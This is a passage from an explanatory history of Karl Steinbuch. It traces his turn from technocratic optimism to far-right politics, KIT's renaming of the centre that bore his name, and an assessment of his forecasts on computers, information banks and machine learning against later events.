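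Steinbuch explained his new position in *Kurskorrektur* (1973) ("Course Correction"), which opposed the views of the political left and reached its seventh printing within the year. His lectures and articles from 1974, listed in Archivportal-D's record *Eigenes 9*, include "On the Intellectual Climate in Our Country", "The Unconscious State" and "Plea for Our Liberal Constitutional State". At the end of May 1974 he spoke in Munich at a CDU and CSU congress on the freedom of the press and of information, although in 1968 he had wanted to bring the means of communication under social control.

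### More programmes than anyone can follow

Two weeks before the Munich congress, Schmolke asked in a lecture to Latin American journalists in Pamplona whether an informed world would be a better one. He noted that Steinbuch himself had become more sceptical. Schmolke's own doubts concerned the amount of information on offer, and he supported them with figures on West German broadcasting. A single station broadcasting around the clock would have needed twenty years to air all the radio programmes sent out in 1972 by the country's nine regional public broadcasters, which together formed the ARD.

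| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD radio programmes broadcast in one year | 13.1 years' worth (1963) | 20.0 years' worth (1972) | +53% |
| Average daily use of television, radio and newspapers | 3 h 8 min (1964) | 3 h 34 min (1970) | +14% |
| Television's share of that daily use | 70 min (1964) | 113 min (1970) | +61% |

The periods differ in length, so the totals exaggerate the contrast. Converted to annual rates, radio output still grew about twice as fast as media use, at about 4.8 per cent a year compared with about 2.2 per cent. Television accounted for more than the whole increase in media use. Time spent on radio and newspapers fell from 118 minutes a day to 101, even though radio stations were broadcasting more.

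These figures do not show that anyone was less well informed. A listener in Hamburg could not receive most of what Munich broadcast, stations repeated some programmes and borrowed others from one another, and Schmolke counted entertainment as information. People also do not need to hear everything, just as a library does not get worse for its readers when it buys more books than they can finish, as long as they can find the ones they need.

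Schmolke's example from science is more telling, because a scientist does have to keep up with a field. He took it from a book on scientific documentation by M. Scheele, who assumed a reading rate of 30 pages an hour for eight hours a day. In 1879 a physiologist working at that rate needed 37 days and 4 hours to read a year's journals in his subject, which comes to about 9,000 pages. By 1930 he would have needed more than a year, and by 1940 more than two, so from then on even the most diligent specialist depended on someone else's selection.

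Newspaper readers depended on selection too. The German press agency dpa received between 450,000 and 500,000 words a day and passed on about nine per cent of them. Studies of editors making such choices found that time pressure and the newspaper's organisation influenced them, as did the content of the news. Steinbuch could reasonably have answered that computers would help people search and sort. But whoever decides how the computer sorts then has the editor's power, and a society that wants to be informed must still ask how that person uses it.

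Schmolke feared that people would shield themselves from the flood of information and eventually grow indifferent to it. He still opposed letting any authority regulate the supply, because he thought that would lead to Orwell's Big Brother. He preferred better training for journalists and more competent audiences, and wanted individuals to remain free to choose even if they often chose badly.

Steinbuch had raised a similar worry earlier. Archivportal-D's *Manuskripte 1970/71* records a talk of October 1971 in which he asked whether the media were overtaxing the consumer. In the next two months he wrote about the future of information banks and called for rational planning of the future. He was therefore already worried about the flood of information while he was still confident about computers and planning.

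### From too much information to disinformation

The titles of Steinbuch's later books show how much his mood had changed since 1966. *Maßlos informiert* ("Informed Beyond Measure") appeared in 1978, and the encyclopedia article *Karl Steinbuch* gives its subtitle as "The Deprivation of Thinking". In 1984 he had another bestseller with *Unsere manipulierte Demokratie* ("Our Manipulated Democracy"), whose subtitle was a question about whether Germans had to live with "the leftist lie". In it he criticised the novelist Heinrich Böll's political views. *Die desinformierte Gesellschaft* ("The Disinformed Society"), whose title reverses that of the 1966 book, followed in 1989.

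These titles mix the complaint that people have too much information, and need help choosing, with the complaint that they are being deceived, and need more honest sources. If people cannot cope with the amount of information, Steinbuch was wrong in 1966 to expect that machines supplying more of it would make society more rational. If opponents are spreading lies, his theory can survive and the opponents are to blame for its disappointing results. To judge by the titles, he moved from the first complaint towards the second.

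Seefried thinks that Steinbuch's basic outlook had not changed much, and that he found in the CSU the technocratic conservatism he had held since the 1960s. Good evidence supports this view. Even in his optimistic years, he had compared technical progress to a vehicle racing ahead ever faster and out of control. He had also written that critical awareness, properly understood, is conservative, because in a fast-changing world people sometimes need new methods to preserve what is valuable. He also remained committed to technology. In 1982 he became chairman of a commission of 28 scientists and business people that drew up guidelines on research and innovation for the government of Baden-Württemberg.

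Steinbuch also kept arguing in much the same way, blaming society's failings on the influence of intellectuals who opposed him. In 1968 he accused the heirs of Romanticism and reaction of controlling what Germans learned and read. By 1984 he was instead accusing the left of manipulating German democracy.

Continuity does not explain everything. Public control of energy and raw materials was not a conservative demand, so Steinbuch either did not mean it or changed his mind. Nor does technocratic conservatism explain where he ended up politically. Many technocratic conservatives stayed in the CDU, but Steinbuch took far-right positions after he retired in 1980, and in old age he wrote regularly for magazines close to the NPD, a right-wing extremist party.

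### How Karlsruhe treats his name

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) named its computing centre the Steinbuch Centre for Computing in 2008, three years after Steinbuch's death. In 2017, the centenary of his birth, KIT's president, Holger Hanselka, said in a press release carried by the science news service idw that KIT did not share Steinbuch's late political views, but that they did not diminish its gratitude to an outstanding pioneer of the information society.

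New research on his youth changed this position. In 2020, the historian Anton F. Guhl published "Course Corrections of a Technocrat", an article on Steinbuch's turn to the right after 1970, in a special issue of *Technikgeschichte* on technology and politics (H-Soz-Kult). In a 2023 press release, KIT cited the article as evidence that Steinbuch had identified with unacceptable acts of war as a young man during the Nazi era. KIT distanced itself from him despite his scientific achievements and announced that it would rename the centre. The finding also weakens Steinbuch's standing to demand, as he did in 1968, that German professors answer for their part in Nazi crimes.

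KIT's *Preventing Extremism* (2024) went further and presented his turn as an example of how extremism can emerge in universities. It announced a conference for that July on what "never again" means, which KIT held because of the renaming. The centre has been called the Scientific Computing Center since 1 January 2024, which keeps the old initials, SCC. KIT's *Scientific Computing Center* page still uses that name. KIT's *The ITIV* still lists Steinbuch among the past directors of his former institute, next to a notice that explains why the university has distanced itself from him.

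## Steinbuch's forecasts compared with events up to 2026

In a press release for Steinbuch's centenary, KIT credited him with forecasting that people would watch films and read text messages on portable minicomputers after the year 2000. People now do both, but KIT did not name the text in which he wrote this or give its year. The date matters because the forecast would have been remarkable in 1966, when a computer filled a room, but ordinary in the late 1990s, when people were already sending text messages by mobile phone.

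KIT links only one specific forecast to *Die informierte Gesellschaft*, so any comparison with later events has to rely mainly on other texts from 1959 to 1970. The comparison also needs a way to distinguish forecasts that could have proved wrong from those that could not. Ulrich (1980) developed one in *Technikprognosen* at the research institute of the West German employment agency, where he compared technology forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s with the situation in 1980. He judged a forecast by the event it named, the date, and details such as region or size. He called a forecast soft if it sounded exact but was too vague to check, such as "structural change will accelerate". A soft forecast is most easily mistaken for a correct one when the later observation is equally vague.

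### Computers in the economy

Steinbuch's most quoted forecast is that within a few decades there would be "hardly any industrial products" without computers woven into them. *Vom Internet der Computer zum Internet der Dinge* (2010), by the Zurich computer scientists Mattern and Flörkemeier, opens with this forecast, credited only to Steinbuch and the year 1966. The Münchner Kreis, a German communications technology association, repeated it in a foreword and said it had come true. Neither names the source. It may be *Die informierte Gesellschaft*, but Steinbuch published other texts that year, including a conference paper on the development of computers, *Gedanken über die Entwicklung der Computer*.

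Whatever its source, the forecast was bold. West Germany had 2,291 computers at the start of 1966, roughly one for every 26,000 people. This figure comes from the consultancy Diebold, whose counts Jansen, Niedermeyr and colleagues at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre analysed in *Untersuchung des Einsatzes von Elektronischen Datenverarbeitungsanlagen in Deutschland* (1969). In 1965 Diebold had expected 5,500 to 6,700 computers by the start of 1975 and a saturated market after that. Three years later the country already had 3,863, and the Karlsruhe group raised the estimate for 1975 to between 10,000 and 14,000. Ulrich reports close to 24,600 computers in 1978, so the market had not become saturated.

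By 2010, according to Mattern and Flörkemeier, manufacturers were equipping sewing machines, exercise bikes, electric toothbrushes and washing machines with computing and network connections. Steinbuch was therefore right about machines and appliances. Taken literally, his forecast is false, because a brick or a screw is an industrial product and contains no computer. A defender could reply that computers control the factory that makes the screw, but Ulrich warned against forecasters choosing terms elastic enough to include or exclude whatever later suits them.

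In July 1967 the Karlsruhe newspaper *Badische Neueste Nachrichten* reported Steinbuch's warning that giving up data-processing research would threaten the competitiveness of German industry. He had an interest in the matter because, according to Aumann, the defence ministry paid for almost all the work of his institute's pattern-recognition group, which from 1966 concentrated on the automatic analysis of aerial photographs, and the government was planning to cut the defence budget.

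German industry remained competitive for decades, but this does not show that the warning was wrong. As Seefried explains in her preface to *2000 Revisited*, a volume on past visions of the year 2000, a published warning can prompt people to prevent what it describes. Jansen and colleagues note that the federal government had begun to support computing, as the United States had long done. The gap in computing between Germany and the United States that worried Steinbuch still has not closed. The companies that dominate operating systems, internet search and cloud computing in Germany are mostly American.

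### Information banks and daily life

KIT links one forecast to the 1966 book, that of "information banks", which it compares to today's internet search engines. It does not say when Steinbuch expected them or how they would work. KIT also credits him with ideas for connecting computers to one another and to objects, but does not name a text in which they appear.

Had anyone scored the information banks in 1980, Steinbuch would have lost. Ulrich counted databases that consumers could use from home among the most striking examples of things forecasters had awaited in vain. Even lawyers and doctors were getting direct access to specialist databases more slowly than expected. Several of his other verdicts on information technology have also aged:

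| Forecast from the 1960s for about 1980 | Ulrich's verdict in 1980 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers use databases from home | Awaited in vain | Ordinary |
| People make calls by video telephone | Awaited in vain | Ordinary |
| Machines can read handwriting | Too optimistic | Ordinary |
| Typing up dictation still takes a person | Correct | Software does it |

The first three forecasters predicted the right invention but got the decade wrong. Steinbuch apparently avoided their mistake by giving no date, which makes his forecast safer but less useful. A company deciding in 1966 whether to build an information bank would have needed to know whether customers would come in ten years or thirty.

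The comparison with search engines also gives Steinbuch too much credit. A bank of information suggests a store whose keepers decide what goes in and can be held responsible for errors by anyone who consults it. A search engine mostly finds and ranks pages that other people have published, whether or not they are true. If Steinbuch meant a store of the first kind, he foresaw how convenient it would be to look things up from a distance, but not the openness of the web.

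Steinbuch's forecast of portable minicomputers suggests that he foresaw cheap personal computers at some point, but the forecast is undated, so it cannot count for or against him. Most adults in Germany now carry a portable computer in the form of a smartphone.

### Education and politics

No available source reports a specific forecast about schools from the 1966 book. German schools did not adopt Steinbuch's 1968 plan for an education based on logic and cybernetics, but this does not refute the plan, because it was a demand rather than a forecast. Schools did try the teaching machines that other forecasters expected, and Ulrich listed computer-aided instruction among the innovations that had arrived and disappeared by 1980. Computers have since returned to classrooms, mostly as tools for learning the traditional subjects.

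On politics, Steinbuch argued in 1966 that humanity was passing from an irrational age to a scientific one. He gave no date for this change and no way to tell when it was complete, so neither the growth of science since then nor the persistence of nationalism and religious conflict can settle whether his forecast was right.

His "cybernetic state" of 1968 was also a proposal. KIT's archivist, Klaus Nippert, describes Steinbuch's view of politics as "central control" with technocratic features, and says this was within the norm at the time. People in both German states then hoped to steer the economy and society by feedback, as engineers steer machines. The promise went unfulfilled, which became a particular burden in East Germany. Public authorities now do much of their routine work on computers, but this has not turned political disputes into technical ones.

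According to Ulrich, the Bundestag, the West German parliament, experimented with computers for voting and then abandoned them. A computer can count several hundred votes faster than a clerk, but faster counting does not make it easier for members to agree on a budget. A public vote also lets citizens see where each member stands.

### Machines that learn their own programs

Steinbuch's forecasts about machine intelligence are better documented. In his lecture of June 1959, he said he expected learning systems to become important in many fields "in the coming decades". He gave translation and the search for new mathematical laws as tasks for machines that find their own programs.

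Steinbuch went further in a 1962 article quoted by Aumann. He wrote that automata would improve on every function known so far through "mutation and selection" of their programs, and would develop functions that their designers had not thought of.

For decades, engineers working on machine translation wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. Later they built systems that used existing translations to calculate how people usually rendered a phrase. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Language models now translate everyday texts fluently without handwritten grammar rules.

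In December 2023 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, a system applied to mathematical problems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs while another program scores the results and keeps the best. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. FunSearch's method is almost literally the "mutation and selection" of programs that Steinbuch had described.

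In May 2025 the same laboratory presented a successor, AlphaEvolve, which found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. By 2026 AI systems were writing complete proofs for problems that had long been unsolved, and programs called proof checkers verified some of these proofs step by step. Machines therefore now find new mathematics, more than sixty years after the lecture.

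### How present systems differ from the learning matrix

The 1969 learning matrix at ZKM has 200 relays, while a large language model has many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Even with billions of relays, a learning matrix would not translate well, because it processes its input differently from a language model.

In the matrix, the designer chose the features, and each one counted separately towards a meaning. The German word *Bank*, an example that Steinbuch did not use, can mean either "bench" or "bank". Suppose the matrix has one input line for each word, and has learned that *Bank* with *auf* ("on") means a bench and *Bank* with *in* means a bank. The sentence *Auf dem Heimweg ging er in die Bank* ("On his way home he went into the bank") switches on the lines for both *auf* and *in*, and the matrix has no way to determine which of them belongs to *Bank*.

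A language model handles the sentence in several steps:

1. It converts each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, the numbers for *Bank* change according to the words around it and their order.
3. From the result it calculates which word should come next in the translation, adds that word and repeats the calculation.

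The matrix was also trained differently from a language model. It strengthened a connection when a feature and a meaning occurred together. During training, a language model predicts the next word of an existing text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the layers respond to useful features that no engineer specified.

Developers often go on to train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, adjusting the weights so that successful lines of reasoning become more likely. This loosely resembles the "mutation and selection" of 1962, but the adjustments are calculated rather than random. In the 1959 lecture, the machine was to test possible actions on an internal model before carrying one out. Similarly, a system that writes proofs can test an argument with a proof checker and discard it if a step fails. Steinbuch had described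 a promising strategy, but his circuit could not carry it out.

In August 1960 Steinbuch told SEL that if his forecast for the learning matrix was even partly right, the firm could gain a noticeable technical lead over its competitors at modest cost. The forecast was specific enough to test, and it was wrong, since no company ever mass-produced the circuit.

His view of computer memory holds up much better. In 1959 he considered storage capacity the brain's greatest advantage over computers, but a temporary one. According to KIT, he showed in the mid-1960s that computer memory capacity was growing exponentially and conjectured that this would continue. A year later, the American engineer Gordon Moore published his similar and much better-known observation about the number of components on a chip. Memory capacity continued to grow for decades.

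Small memories were only part of the obstacle to machine translation. A home computer in 2000 could store the text of thousands of books but still translated badly. Engineers also needed much faster processors, huge collections of digital text, and effective ways of training networks with many layers.

### What Steinbuch overlooked

Privacy is the clearest gap in Steinbuch's forecasts. Ulrich placed Steinbuch's book at the hopeful end of the forecasts about information technology and George Orwell's vision of a controlled and manipulated society at the other. He found that forecasters had hardly recognised the problem of data protection. The danger follows from the idea of an information bank, because officials can use the same system that informs citizens about the government to look up information about those citizens. The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection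 law in 1970, four years after the book appeared.

This was foreseeable in the 1960s. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought almost certain by 2000, including widespread techniques for monitoring and controlling individuals and organisations. They put these techniques among the innovations with controversial consequences. Ulrich suggests that technical experts generally avoided such questions because they lacked the methods to study them and were busy making the technology work. That explanation does not fit Steinbuch well, since he wrote at length about society.

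Steinbuch gave some thought to concentrated ownership. In 1968 he wanted public control of the means of communication, but he was thinking of private owners who failed and needed rescuing. The problem today is that a few companies have succeeded so well with their search engines and social networks that they influence what billions of people see.

The use of information technology to spread falsehood and ideology is a more serious omission, because Steinbuch's 1966 argument depended on better communications helping to dissolve ideologies. A network carries a false report as easily as its correction, and the false one may be more exciting to pass on. Steinbuch complained of disinformation in the 1980s, but as something he believed his opponents were already doing, not as a forecast.

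Steinbuch also did not foresee how important environmental protection would become. Nippert says that Steinbuch, like many people at the time, thought nature conservation slowed economic development. Ulrich lists environmental measures, solar technology and data protection among the developments that had become important by 1980 but that no one had forecast.

### Steinbuch and his contemporaries

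Ulrich estimated that about 30 per cent of technology forecasts had been accurate. He put the figure at 50 per cent for space travel, 25 per cent for computing and 15 per cent for automation. Space forecasters had an advantage because they were describing programmes that governments had already planned and paid for. This supports Steinbuch's reply to Popper that a well-informed observer can foresee expensive technical projects.

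These percentages are rough, and Ulrich acknowledged that the scoring rested on his personal judgement. They also describe 1980, before several computing forecasts that had seemed wrong came true. By that year, about a third of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had arrived at least in part, with 20 years of the forecast period left.

It would be unfair to set a score for Steinbuch beside these figures. His surviving forecasts are few, and admirers have picked out many of them because they came true. Ulrich also thought it mostly pointless to calculate hit rates for individuals. A forecaster who was wrong can blame changed circumstances, and one who was right may owe his success to them. What can be done is to ask of each forecast what would have counted against it:

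| Steinbuch's forecast | What would have counted against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The learning matrix could give SEL a technical lead (1960) | No marketable product | Wrong |
| Computer memories will go on growing exponentially (mid-1960s) | An early and lasting slowdown | Right |
| Computers will be woven into nearly all industrial products within a few decades (1966) | Most new machines and appliances still without computers | Right for these, false if taken literally |
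| Learning systems will matter in many fields in the coming decades (1959) | Very little, since he named neither fields nor a date | Right, but soft |
| Humanity is entering a rational, scientific age (1966) | Nothing that both sides would accept | Cannot be tested |

Most of these forecasts give a direction without an amount, and Ulrich showed how much easier that is. Someone who tosses a coin to guess whether a quantity will rise or fall has a 1 in 32 chance of being right five years running. Someone who guesses which of six ranges is correct has only a 1 in 36 chance of being right twice. Steinbuch knew the technology well and had data on the growth of memories, so he was not guessing, but his knowledge helped much less with the social forecasts. Ulrich found the same imbalance among forecasters generally. Some had predicted computers' access times and storage densities very precisely,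 but hardly anyone had foreseen how computers would affect society.
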